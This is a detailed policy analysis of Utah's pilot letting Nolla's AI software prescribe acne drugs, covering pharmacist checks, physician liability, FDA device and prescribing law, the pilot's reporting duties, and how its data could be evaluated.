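A pharmacist who receives one of Nolla's prescriptions should see a physician's name and identifier, as on any other. Doctronic's renewals also show that an AI system produced them, but the Office doesn't promise this for Nolla's prescriptions in its FAQ. It should, because a pharmacist who knows that no doctor has seen the patient has good reason to ask an extra question. The law firm Quarles asks in its newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* how prescription records will show AI's involvement.

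The Office requires every company whose pilot includes prescriptions to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional the company employs. In the refill pilots, pharmacists may also escalate any AI-generated order to one of the company's physicians. Pharmacists can ordinarily refuse to fill a prescription they believe is invalid or unsafe, and the Office's account of the pilots mentions no exception.

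The direct line is less useful for a first prescription than for a refill. A pharmacist with doubts about a Doctronic renewal can ask for the original prescriber's contact details and call a doctor who knows the patient and doesn't work for the company. With Nolla there may be no such doctor. The person who answers the phone works for Nolla and may be opening the file for the first time.

Quarles also asks how a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" applies when AI makes the decision. The phrase comes from federal rules on controlled substances, which make pharmacists share responsibility for ensuring that a prescription is legitimate. The pilots exclude those drugs, so the federal rule doesn't apply directly, but pharmacists still have professional duties under state law.

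Prescriptions filled outside Utah are a harder problem, because Utah's promise not to enforce its rules doesn't bind other states, and some of them are adding restrictions. Oregon, for example, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. Nolla's agreement may avoid this problem for most prescriptions, because it lets the company send patient data to "licensed Utah pharmacists, pharmacies, or treating providers". A patient who wanted to fill a prescription in Idaho would probably have to direct Nolla to share her data under the separate exception for consent, and the Idaho pharmacist would still have to decide whether the prescription was valid there.

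### Whether physicians should answer for decisions they never saw

Public Citizen objects that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI companies "seek to avoid equivalent accountability". If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month with a 1% error rate, and one physician reviewed a 10% sample, that physician could be the prescriber of record for about 108 wrong prescriptions a year that they never saw.

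The usual reply is that naming a physician protects patients by giving them someone to sue under rules courts already understand, and someone whose insurance may pay if the company fails. Public Citizen partly agrees, saying that AI must not practice medicine "absent clear physician accountability". The physicians also choose this work, presumably for pay, and can leave. Doctors already take some responsibility for patients they never meet when they supervise physician assistants.

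An assistant is personally liable and can lose a license, but software can't, which weakens the comparison between them. The assistant's share of the blame has to go to the physician, the company or nobody. Most of it should go to the company, which built the software, profits from it and is the only party that can fix it.

Naming a physician is still worth keeping, but it is fair only if the physician has real authority over the software and is not there mainly to be sued. The physician should be able to pause the prescribing without the company's permission, see every complaint, and refuse a change to the protocol. Nolla should also agree to pay any damages caused by the software's mistakes rather than the physician's own.

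Another approach is to license the company. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, proposes this in its *Clinical AI Services Act*. A company that ran clinical AI would hold a state license, which the regulator could suspend if the software performed badly. But licensing alone wouldn't compensate injured patients, so such a law would also need to set what the company owes them and how much insurance it must carry.

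Utah hasn't settled whose prescription it is or who answers for harm. In slides for a state board, Boyd, the Office's director, lists liability, professional conduct standards and unlicensed practice among the areas stakeholders have asked the Office to examine, and asks for the board's advice on them.

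## Open questions under federal drug and device law

Utah can relax only its own rules. Nolla must still obtain any federal permit its service needs and show it to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on request. If the FDA decided that Nolla was marketing an unauthorized medical device, or that pharmacies were dispensing its drugs without valid prescriptions, Utah's permission would be no defense.

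In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device and whether it needed and received FDA permission before the pilot began. She also asked whether an AI tool may prescribe acne drugs or only licensed humans may.

Two physicians approve each prescription in the pilot's first stage, so the device question is more serious than the prescribing question at that point. The prescribing question becomes serious in the later stages, when prescriptions go out before a physician has seen the case.

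### Whether the software is a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's broad definition of a device covers a machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and that doesn't work mainly through chemical action in the body. Software can meet this definition. Nolla says its app identifies acne, grades it and selects a treatment, which is close to the statute's wording.

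An app that prescribes tretinoin almost certainly wouldn't qualify as a wellness product, even if Nolla argued that acne is a cosmetic problem. The FDA loosened its policy on wellness products in January 2026, but these products still may not diagnose or treat a disease, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The FDA also regulates acne creams as drugs, even those sold without a prescription. An app that rated oily skin and suggested a moisturizer might qualify.

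A better argument would rely on an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions that software must meet to qualify. The table applies them to Nolla's pilot.

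| Condition for the exemption | Stage one | Stages two and three |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from certain devices | Fails, because it analyzes face scans | Fails |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| It supports or advises a health professional | Arguable, because physicians get the recommendation but patients use the app | Fails, because the software acts before a physician sees the case |
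| The professional can review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software | Possible, if physicians see the scans, the answers and the reasoning | Fails |

Software must meet every condition to qualify for the exemption, so the face scan probably disqualifies Nolla's AI at every stage. The FDA's 2022 guidance counted dermatology pictures taken for a medical purpose as medical images, and Gonzalez and Newberger describe no change on this point in the 2026 version. That would weaken any argument from Nolla that a phone photograph isn't a "medical image" like an X-ray.

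According to Covington, one of the new examples covers software that uses a radiologist's written findings to suggest a diagnosis, which the FDA may leave alone as long as the software doesn't analyze the scan itself. By the same reasoning, a program that worked from a dermatologist's description of Maria's acne would have a much better claim to the exemption than one that analyzes images of her face.

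In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single treatment if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is more lenient than the old guidance, but it probably doesn't help Nolla, because its software fails the image condition and mild acne usually has several appropriate treatments.

The guidance also makes no exception for software that serves patients directly. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device. Earlier drafts proposed not to regulate some of these products, but the FDA dropped the idea from the 2022 guidance and didn't restore it in 2026, according to Covington. The FDA also planned to revise its separate policy on mobile medical apps in the fiscal year that ended in September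 2026. That revision could matter more to Nolla only if it covered software that diagnoses patients as well as simpler symptom checkers.

The argument that Nolla's AI is a medical device is stronger than the same argument about Doctronic's refill software, which photographs a pill bottle rather than the patient. Even so, Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", according to excerpts in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*.

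Nolla would face this problem even without the Utah pilot, because its ordinary $59 service also uses software to assess face scans. A clinician reviews the treatment plan, but the software still analyzes the images. If the FDA considers the Utah app a device, it would probably say the same about the version Nolla sells in other states.

### Whether Nolla needed FDA permission

Being a device doesn't always mean needing the FDA's permission. The agency exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale, and it sometimes chooses not to enforce a requirement. For devices that do need review, there are three main routes:

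- **510(k) clearance:** The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo classification:** The FDA reviews a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and sets rules for later ones like it.
- **Premarket approval:** The company submits much more extensive evidence, usually for a high-risk device.

The FDA's De Novo pathway seems the natural route for Nolla if, as the company says, its software is the first of its kind. The harm from a wrong acne cream is usually limited, which is a reason not to require the most demanding review. But the software also determines which patients don't need to see a doctor, so the FDA would have reason to consider missed diseases as well as skin irritation.

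Nolla doesn't seem to have announced an FDA clearance or said whether it has applied for one. The "regulatory authorization" in its press release appears to mean Utah's permission. A clearance would normally appear in the FDA's public databases, but the agency generally keeps pending applications confidential, so Nolla may have applied without announcing it. Under the agreement, the Office could ask Nolla for any FDA clearance, and it should publish the answer.

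Gerke said that a device that needs FDA authorization must have it before it reaches the market, even at the pilot stage, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*. For research, a company can test an unauthorized device on patients without first applying to the FDA if the device doesn't pose a significant risk, an ethics committee approves, and the patients give informed consent.

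Nolla may not meet the conditions for that route. It couldn't promote the device as a commercial product or charge more than it needed to recover its costs. Its $4.99 monthly fee might be low enough, but advertising an app that offers treatment to the public looks more like selling a product than recruiting for a study. The Office's FAQ describes several layers of review for the pilot but doesn't mention an ethics committee.

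An FDA review could also provide evidence that Utah's process hasn't made public. The agency would probably ask how often the software mistakes rosacea for acne, how well it works on dark skin, and what happens when patients take poor photographs. But a review could easily take a year, as long as the pilot's first term. The delay would be a real drawback if the app helps people who would otherwise get no care, but Nolla could gather much of this evidence while physicians still approve every prescription.

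### Why "practicing medicine" may not be an exemption

States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives argue that their AI falls under state authority, Perrone reported, and Utah makes the same argument, according to Bressman. *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions* reports some support for this view from Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, who said that software designed to renew prescriptions is effectively practicing medicine and would typically fall under state regulation.

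State medical licensing and federal device regulation can both apply to the same treatment. A surgeon needs a state license, and the scalpel is a federally regulated device. Software that does a doctor's work can also be a device. Diagnosing eye disease is part of practicing medicine, but in 2018 the FDA reviewed and authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician having to interpret them.

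Nolla's software performs a similar task when it examines a face, so the practice-of-medicine argument is weak for the scan. The argument is stronger for the last step, turning a diagnosis into a prescription, because states have traditionally licensed prescribing. Even if the FDA left that step to Utah, it could still regulate the scan.

Mario Aguilar, a reporter at STAT, questioned Doctronic's version of the argument after talking to more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts. In *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?* (2026), he concludes that Doctronic may be planning to market a medical device without authorization, and that the law is less clear than the company suggests.

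### Who may write a prescription under federal law

Federal law lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", with further rules for oral orders and refills. Dispensing the drug any other way makes it "misbranded", even if its label is accurate. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen note that misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties.

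The word "licensed" refers mainly to state licenses, so Utah's law matters. A Utah physician is clearly a practitioner licensed by law. In stage one, two physicians examine each case and approve the prescription before it goes out under a physician's name. Although the software drafts the order, the final prescription seems no less valid than one a nurse prepared for a doctor to sign.

In the later stages, Nolla would probably have to argue, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does for the refill pilots, that the physician of record can approve an order through the protocol.

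Standing orders, like those for flu shots, offer some support. Before naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription, many states let pharmacists supply it under a standing order from a doctor who had never met the patient.

Nolla's physicians can decide in advance how to treat acne, but diagnosing it requires a judgment about each patient. If the software makes that judgment and no physician reviews it, describing the order as the physician's own prescription is much less convincing.

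The purpose of the federal rule also favors a stricter reading. One reason the statute makes a drug prescription-only is that it isn't safe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. In stage two, a physician reviews every case within a week, which can reasonably be called supervision. That is harder to argue for stage three, when a physician may never see about nine in ten routine cases.

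Gerke reads the law even more strictly. Discussing Doctronic's renewals, Gerke told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that the plain text requires a licensed human physician rather than an AI tool, and that a human clinician probably has to be involved in the decision. That reading would allow Nolla's stage one but put both later stages in doubt.

Another defense would be to call the software itself the practitioner. Steinbrook (2026), in the Public Citizen column *Outrage of the Month*, says it remains unclear whether "practitioner" can apply to something nonhuman. Even if it can, the software would have to be "licensed by law", and the Division's promise not to enforce a licensing rule isn't a license.

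Gerke, Parikh and Cohen argue that federal law would override Utah's if the state allowed AI to prescribe without a licensed prescriber's supervision. The state's agreement could remain valid as a promise about Utah's own enforcement, but it couldn't make an invalid prescription valid under federal law. Steinbrook writes that drugs dispensed without a licensed practitioner's prescription would have been misbranded if Utah hadn't waived its rules, which overstates the waiver's effect.

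Pharmacies have a direct stake in the answer because they dispense the drugs. Nolla could also be liable for causing the violation. Even if the FDA never acted, a large chain might refuse the prescriptions because it decided that a small amount of tretinoin sales wasn't worth the legal risk.

If Nolla recommended only drugs that patients can buy without a prescription, such as benzoyl peroxide and adapalene 0.1% gel, it would avoid the prescribing question but not the device question, because the app would still diagnose acne from a scan.

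### What the FDA has said and done

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, reports that in January 2026 the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. That seems to support Utah's view, but the FDA has also said it believes it has authority over medical AI, according to *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*. Its refusal to comment is therefore a poor guide to its legal position.

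Bressman wrote that, as of April, the FDA hadn't commented publicly on the pilot and Doctronic said it hadn't communicated with the agency, though this might soon change. In July, Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. These statements are of little help in judging Nolla's case, because its product is mainly image software with a form.

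The FDA doesn't seem to have taken action against any of Utah's prescribing pilots or commented publicly on Nolla's. It may have decided that other products are more dangerous. An agency that also has to deal with contaminated medicines and faulty heart valves is unlikely to prioritize enforcement over a skin cream that causes irritation.

The FDA's inaction does not amount to permission, however. Schiller told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as federal officials have with medical marijuana, or might later require the companies to comply. Even with that deference, marijuana businesses that were legal under state law had trouble with banks and federal taxes. Nolla could face similar caution from insurers, pharmacies and investors while its federal status remains unclear.

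If the FDA objected, returning to full physician review might not fix the problem. It would largely answer an objection about who writes the prescription, but the software would still analyze medical images. To fix both problems, Nolla would need FDA authorization, an agency decision not to enforce the device rules, or a different product.

The Office says its pilots "complement, rather than disrupt, federal authority" and don't interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction over drugs, software and devices. It also says it coordinates with federal partners. Its director, Zach Boyd, was more open about the uncertainty in January, when he described the products as "devices — maybe you could call them devices" that purport to practice medicine. He said the state's approach was to take care of its own side.

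The Office is right that it doesn't claim to override federal law in its agreement, but patients can't tell from that whether Nolla complies with federal law. The FAQ also doesn't cover whether anyone has asked the FDA about this pilot. Utah could reasonably require each company to state in its agreement whether it considers its software a device, why, and what it has told the FDA. This would take little effort and wouldn't require the state to settle the legal question.

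### The Healthy Technology Act

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* in January 2025. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner under the federal prescribing rule if state law authorized it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it.

The bill alone wouldn't make Nolla's later stages clearly legal. Without FDA authorization, the software would fail the second condition. It might also fail the first, because Utah has relaxed its licensing rules for Nolla without saying that the software is licensed to prescribe. A court would have to decide whether an agreement made under a state statute satisfies that condition.

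If Nolla met both conditions, the software could be the prescriber under federal law, and the company would no longer need to argue that a physician makes every prescription in advance. Utah could still require a physician of record, and would have good reason to, because the federal definition doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient.

Gerke and Bressman also treat the bill as evidence about current law, since there would be little need for it if AI could already prescribe. Bressman's conclusion that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" seems fair, but one representative's bill can't show much more than that. The bill's official title says it would "clarify" that AI can qualify to prescribe, so a company could argue that Schweikert thought the law already pointed that way.

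The bill has little chance of passing in its current form. It has been in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

States may raise the question of whether an AI can be a licensed practitioner before Congress does. Perrone reported that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed formal licenses for AI medical services, with many of the proposals based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. A company with such a license would have a better claim to be "licensed by law" than Nolla has under Utah's agreement. It would still have to persuade a court that a practitioner needn't be human, and a state license wouldn't replace FDA review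 of a device.

### Federal policy on state AI laws

The president signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 aimed at a more uniform and less burdensome national AI policy. It directs federal agencies to look for state AI laws that obstruct that policy, and contemplates lawsuits and pressure through federal funding, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

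Utah's program is an unlikely first target because it removes obstacles for AI companies. Sheppard Mullin says the state's pilots may fit the order's aims, but their reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny if later federal standards differ. The order doesn't repeal states' authority over medical practice, and an executive order can't change the federal drug and device statute. So both of Gerke's questions would remain even if the administration strongly supported the pilot.

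An act of Congress that overrode state AI laws would not necessarily help Nolla. If it struck down the Utah law that created the pilot program but left ordinary medical licensing rules in place, Nolla would lose its relief from those rules, and its software could again count as practicing medicine without a license. If it removed only the state's conditions, the software might keep operating with fewer reports and weaker physician review. A law that expressly protected state sandboxes would avoid both outcomes, but Nolla would still have to justify its position to the FDA unless Congress also relaxed the federal rules.

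## What the pilot reports and what its data can show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence. It wants each pilot to help it decide whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should require. For Nolla, the rule is roughly that a licensed person must decide on a patient's first prescription.

### What Nolla must report

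The agreement refers to "mandatory reporting, statistical validation, and evaluation requirements". The Office describes the main reporting duties in its FAQ on care pathway pilots, and it has a separate guide to what it expects from healthcare pilots in general.

| Report | Recipient | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | The state | Monthly | Required |
| Operational report with agreement rates, hard-stop logs, escalation rates and complaints | The state | Quarterly | Required |
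| Notice of a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event | State regulators | Within 24 hours | Required |
| Decision logs without patients' identities | Outside auditors | No published schedule | Required |
| Meeting to discuss the data so far | The Office | Monthly | General expectation |
| Public report or announcement | The public | Quarterly | General expectation |
| Annual report | The Office | By the end of month 11, about 5 September 2027 | General expectation |

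The general expectations bind Nolla only if its own agreement or protocol repeats them. The required reports may not be guaranteed either, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy placed one of the two reporting clauses among the general obligations it can waive in writing.

The Office also doesn't specify in its FAQ when the 24-hour period starts. If it started when the patient was injured, Nolla couldn't meet the deadline for a patient who went to the hospital with severe colitis on Saturday and told the company at a check-in on Wednesday. The period presumably starts when Nolla learns of the event, so the state could hear of an injury days after it happened.

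Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL, more loosely, that the monthly reports cover things like the number of patients served and "any outcomes they've observed". That wording doesn't make clear whether Nolla has to measure outcomes or only report those it notices.

State law requires the Office to audit companies during their pilots, and the Office says it verifies the key figures they report. Technical auditing firms and academic health organizations are to review the decision logs and try to break the software's safeguards. The Office doesn't name Nolla's auditors in its FAQ. It signed contracts with two large health systems in October that might cover this work, but KPCW doesn't connect them to Nolla.

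### What the public should learn each quarter

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects each quarterly public report to include the pilot's current phase, the date of each move to a new phase, and the results that justified the move. The report should also describe in general terms the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI, and compare how often that happened with how often human reviewers disagree with each other.

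These are good things to publish. The description of the rejected cases would give readers some idea of how serious the disagreements were, which the agreement rate can't show.

Comparing the software's disagreement with physicians to physicians' disagreement with each other is also sensible, but Nolla's first stage could easily make that comparison misleading. If two physicians each independently reject 4% of the software's prescriptions, each disagrees with the software 4% of the time. They disagree with each other in about 7.7% of cases, because that is how often exactly one of them rejects a prescription. The software would appear to agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, even if every rejection was justified.

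The same is true of any rejection rate below 50%, not only 4%. If each of two physicians independently rejects a share *p* of the prescriptions, they disagree with each other in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is more than *p*. The software loses this built-in advantage only if each physician also rejects at least half of the prescriptions the other rejects.

A fair baseline would require two physicians to choose treatments for the same patients without seeing the software's choice. Nolla could then compare all three choices in the same way. After stage one, it would have to arrange this separately, because only one physician reviews each case and the pilot no longer produces any comparison between physicians.

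The public might also not learn how stage one went until physicians no longer review every case. If the quarters run from 5 October, the first public report would cover the period to about 5 January 2027, but at the fastest permitted pace, the pilot could enter stage three on 28 December. The state could avoid this problem by publishing the results of each stage before it approves the next.

### Results published so far

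As of early December 2026, neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published any results from the pilot, including the number of patients, the agreement rate and any adverse events. The 96% agreement rate that ASCO AI in Oncology reported comes from before the launch. Nolla has probably sent the state at least one monthly report. Anyone can request it under Utah's public records law, although the company could claim that parts of it are commercially sensitive.

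The Office must also report to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year on its findings, its agreements and the laws it recommends. The report is public, but the 2026 edition seems hard to find. It could not have shown much about Nolla, because the pilot was less than eight weeks old at the deadline. No patient will have used a cream for 12 weeks until 28 December.

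So the silence is not suspicious yet. It would become harder to excuse if January passed without a public report.

### Whether the data can show that the rule should change

Bad results from the pilot could give the state a good reason to keep the rule as it is, and they would be easier to interpret than good results. If the software prescribed to patients who had said they were pregnant, or if physicians kept finding rosacea among the cases it treated as acne, the problem would be clear without a comparison group.

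The pilot has no group of similar patients receiving ordinary care, so its data can't show whether Nolla's patients do better or worse than they would have under that care. If 70% of them had noticeably fewer spots after 12 weeks, a telehealth doctor treating the same people might have helped 60%, or 80%. Some would also have improved without any treatment.

The state could learn something by comparing patients across the three stages, because the amount of physician review changes between them. But the stages also take place at different times of year, the software may change between them, and the first 100 people to try an AI prescriber may differ from the next 500. Stage one would also average only 12 or 13 patients for each of the eight treatments, too few to say much about any one of them.

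Patients in the pilot have chosen to pay for an app and let software pick their drug. They are probably more comfortable with phones than the average Utah adult, and perhaps more willing to fill in a weekly form. The results may be a fair guide to how the app works for people who want it, but not to what would happen if an insurer or clinic steered all its acne patients to similar software.

Dropouts could distort the results even more. If 500 people start treatment, 300 are still checking in at week 12, and 210 of those have improved, Nolla could truthfully report that 70% of the patients it followed got better. The rate for everyone who started could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the 200 missing patients improved, to 82%, if all of them did. Nolla should report how many people started and how many stayed, and try to contact a random sample of those who left.

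The count of side effects has a similar weakness, because patients have to report them. The weekly check-ins could help a lot if they ask directly about burning, peeling and swelling. But if Nolla starts asking better questions, reported side effects might rise even if actual side effects don't, so the state needs to know how the questions are worded as well as the total.

The larger problem is that none of the measures the Office names for the quarterly reports tracks the condition of patients' skin. Agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints describe how the system behaves, and all could look excellent even if patients' acne stayed the same.

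Nolla is unusually well placed to measure outcomes, since its patients can photograph their faces at every stage of treatment. Dermatologists should count the active spots in at least some of those photographs, so that the company doesn't rely only on the software's own severity scores. If the software mistakes old dark marks for active acne, it will make the same mistake at week 12, and a patient whose acne has cleared may appear not to have improved.

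The Office asks about benefits in the annual report, where a company can present evidence of better access, convenience or adherence. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026), Boyd named access to care as one of the problems the Office wants AI to address. Nolla says AI matters most when it gives people care they would otherwise go without, and it hopes the app will free dermatologists to spend more time on patients at risk of skin cancer.

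Treating someone who would otherwise have done nothing about their acne doesn't free up a dermatologist's time, so the two claimed benefits can't both apply to the same patient. Nolla could find out which benefit is more common by asking each new patient what they would have done without the app. The answers would be imperfect, but asking would take little effort, and the state can't judge either claim without this or similar information.

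### A comparison with ordinary telehealth

A randomized trial would answer the state's question much better. Utah adults who thought they had mild or moderate acne would all take the same photographs and fill in the same questionnaire. The trial would then randomly assign half of them to Nolla's software and half to an ordinary telehealth clinician, who would not see the software's recommendation. It would need to assign people before anyone diagnosed them, because a trial limited to confirmed acne patients would not test the hardest part of the software's job, which is telling acne from other conditions.

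Patients in the software group would get prescriptions on stage-two terms, with a physician reviewing each one within a week. The telehealth clinicians could prescribe whatever they normally would, including pills. That makes the test harder for Nolla, but it reflects the care patients could otherwise get.

The main result would be the change in the number of spots after 12 weeks, as counted by dermatologists who didn't know which group a patient was in. Nolla would only have to show that its patients did not do much worse than the clinicians' patients, a standard statisticians call non-inferiority.

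The number of patients needed depends on how much worse is acceptable. Suppose the state would tolerate a difference of up to 10 percentage points. For a patient who starts with 40 spots, that is the difference between having 20 left and having 24. Suppose also that the change in spots varies between patients with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Both figures are assumptions, and a real trial should base the second on earlier acne studies. If the two approaches work equally well, the number of patients needed in each group for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority is about

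*n* = 2 × 35² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 10² ≈ 258.

If 30% of patients drop out, the trial would need to enroll about 370 in each group, or 740 in total. Stage two allows up to 500 patients, so the software group would fit within that limit. A stricter margin of 5 points would require four times as many people, nearly 3,000, which is probably too many for one acne app in Utah.

The same trial could measure three other things:

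- **Side effects:** Both groups would answer the same weekly questions. If 20% of patients in each group had troublesome irritation, the trial could estimate the difference between groups to within about 7 points either way. It would still be far too small to compare rare, serious reactions.
- **Time to treatment:** The clock would run from the patient's first request until they had the drug in hand. Stopping it when the software issued a prescription would flatter Nolla, because some patients never collect the drug.
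- **Cost:** The total would include the subscription or visit, the drug, clinicians' time and any later appointments to fix a bad first choice.

Doctronic listed video visits at $39, so one visit for each of the 370 telehealth patients would cost about $14,400. If a dermatologist needed three minutes to count the spots in each set of photographs, two sets for each of the 740 patients would take 74 hours and cost about $11,000 at $150 an hour. Recruiting and managing the patients might well cost more than both, so the total would be a significant but not unreasonable expense for a small company.

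A trial would have to begin by the end of February 2027 to finish before the annual report is due. At 50 people a week, enrollment would take 15 weeks, and the last people enrolled would need another 12 weeks of treatment.

Ordinary telehealth companies didn't have to pass such a trial before they began treating acne, but licensed clinicians made their treatment decisions, and Utah is considering whether to do without that. If a trial is too much to ask, Nolla could compare its Utah patients with customers of its $59 service in other states, where a clinician reviews the software's plan. The two groups would pay different prices and probably differ in other ways, so the evidence would be weaker than a trial's, but it would be more useful than having no comparison.

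### Ending, extending or changing the law

The first term ends around 5 October 2027 unless the Office stops the pilot sooner. If the Office does nothing, the relief lapses and the old rules apply again. Nolla could presumably keep treating Utah patients if a clinician approved each prescription, as in its existing service. The Office doesn't explain in its FAQ what would happen to patients who are partway through treatment, and Nolla should tell patients this before they join.

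To continue the pilot, Nolla has to ask for an extension and justify it. The Office expects that request in the annual report, which is also supposed to summarize the pilot's safety and benefits. Nolla would therefore be asking for another year in the same document where it gives the main account of its results, so the Office should publish the auditors' findings alongside it.

The annual report will also lack 12-week results for patients who start treatment after about 13 June 2027, less than 12 weeks before it is due. They could be a large share of all patients treated if the pilot grows quickly in stage three. An extension would make sense if the results were promising but incomplete and the state used the extra year to answer a specific question, not just to enroll more people.

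The Office can't change the underlying rule. The Legislature would have to amend a statute, and the Division could change its own regulations through the usual rulemaking. A company may propose a change of law in its annual report, and the Office can recommend one to the Legislature.

Even excellent results would probably not lead to a new law before the first term expired. The Legislature meets in general session from January to early March, and most new laws take effect in May. Lawmakers who waited for the annual report would normally take up a bill in early 2028, so Nolla would need an extension to keep prescribing until a law took effect. The bill the Office drafted in November 2026 could come up in the 2027 session, when the pilot will have produced very little data. The lack of data matters less because the draft would still require an agreement for AI that acts before a clinician's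 review.

If lawmakers eventually replace the agreements with a permanent rule, they will have to decide how far to generalize from Nolla's results, which would be evidence about one version of one company's software, used for acne with eight mild drugs. Those results couldn't justify a rule that lets any company's AI prescribe for acne, let alone for other conditions. A better law would set a test that each product must pass, and Nolla's pilot could help the state work out what that test should measure.

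## Reactions from doctors, officials and the press

Nolla and the state defend the pilot mainly as a way to reach people who now wait for care or go without it. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that people are dissatisfied with the healthcare system and that it has too few workers, long waits and high prices. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, contrasts treatment "in minutes" with long waits or no care. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, asked KSL whether someone with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would want dermatologists "busy seeing a lot of basic acne cases".

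### Waits for a dermatologist in Utah

Doctronic's *Can an AI Doctor Prescribe Acne Medication?* puts the typical wait for a dermatologist at four to six weeks. Doctronic has a reason to choose a high figure because it sells an alternative to waiting, but surveys of large US cities have found average waits of about five weeks. Comparable figures for Utah are hard to find. Waits and drives are probably longer for the state's rural residents, because specialists tend to work in or near Salt Lake City, Provo and Ogden, where most of the population lives.

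The Utah Department of Commerce says that most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers and that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. These figures are a good argument for Legion Health's psychiatric pilot, but they don't measure how long people wait for acne treatment.

ASCO AI in Oncology supports Wenus's case by saying that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert". Such counts usually include people who live far from a hospital, an emergency room or a pharmacy. An acne app can't replace a hospital or an emergency room, but Nolla can send treatment directly to patients who have no pharmacy nearby.

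### Whether the pilot frees time for melanoma

Fadul's argument has some merit in Utah, which has one of the highest melanoma rates in the country. But the pilot can free very little of dermatologists' time in its first two stages.

If a quarter of the first 500 patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist for 15 minutes each, the pilot would save dermatologists about 31 hours. Physicians would spend about 30 hours checking the prescriptions, assuming three minutes per review, with two physicians reviewing each of the first 100 cases and one reviewing each of the rest. The arrangement could still be worthwhile if family doctors do the checking, but it wouldn't ease a general shortage of physicians.

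In stage three, however, the same assumptions give about 62 hours saved and 5 hours of routine review for every 1,000 patients. Fadul's argument therefore depends on the lighter review that worries the pilot's critics.

Two other things limit the benefit. Acne is most common in teenagers, and the pilot excludes anyone under 18, so many of the acne patients who now see dermatologists will keep doing so. Some dermatologists would use the time they save to check more moles, but others might offer more cosmetic treatments, which often pay better.

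### Price and speed of services with human prescribers

In 2025, Nolla Health launched an acne service in which clinicians reviewed the treatment plans, and promised that customers could "Ditch Your Dermatologist's Waitlist". If that was true, patients could already avoid the wait for an office visit a year before Utah relaxed any rules for the company.

Other companies offer similar services. Miiskin connects Utah patients with dermatologists online for $30 to $59 a consultation, according to DermCollective. Doctronic combines an AI interview with a 15-to-30-minute physician consultation and says patients can pick up their acne medicine the same day. The speeds in the table are the companies' own claims.

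| Service | Who decides on the prescription | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla's Utah pilot | Software; two physicians must approve in stage one | $4.99 a month; drug probably extra | 10 to 15 minutes, plus the physicians' review in stage one |
| Nolla's ordinary service | A clinician, who reviews the software's plan | $59 a month, including topical drugs | No figure given |
| Miiskin | A dermatologist | $30 to $59 a consultation | Perhaps less instant than AI |
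| Doctronic | A physician, after an AI interview | $39 for an ordinary video visit | Under an hour |

Seeing an online physician instead of visiting a dermatologist's office can save a patient weeks. Nolla's software saves less than an hour beyond that, and may save no time in stage one.

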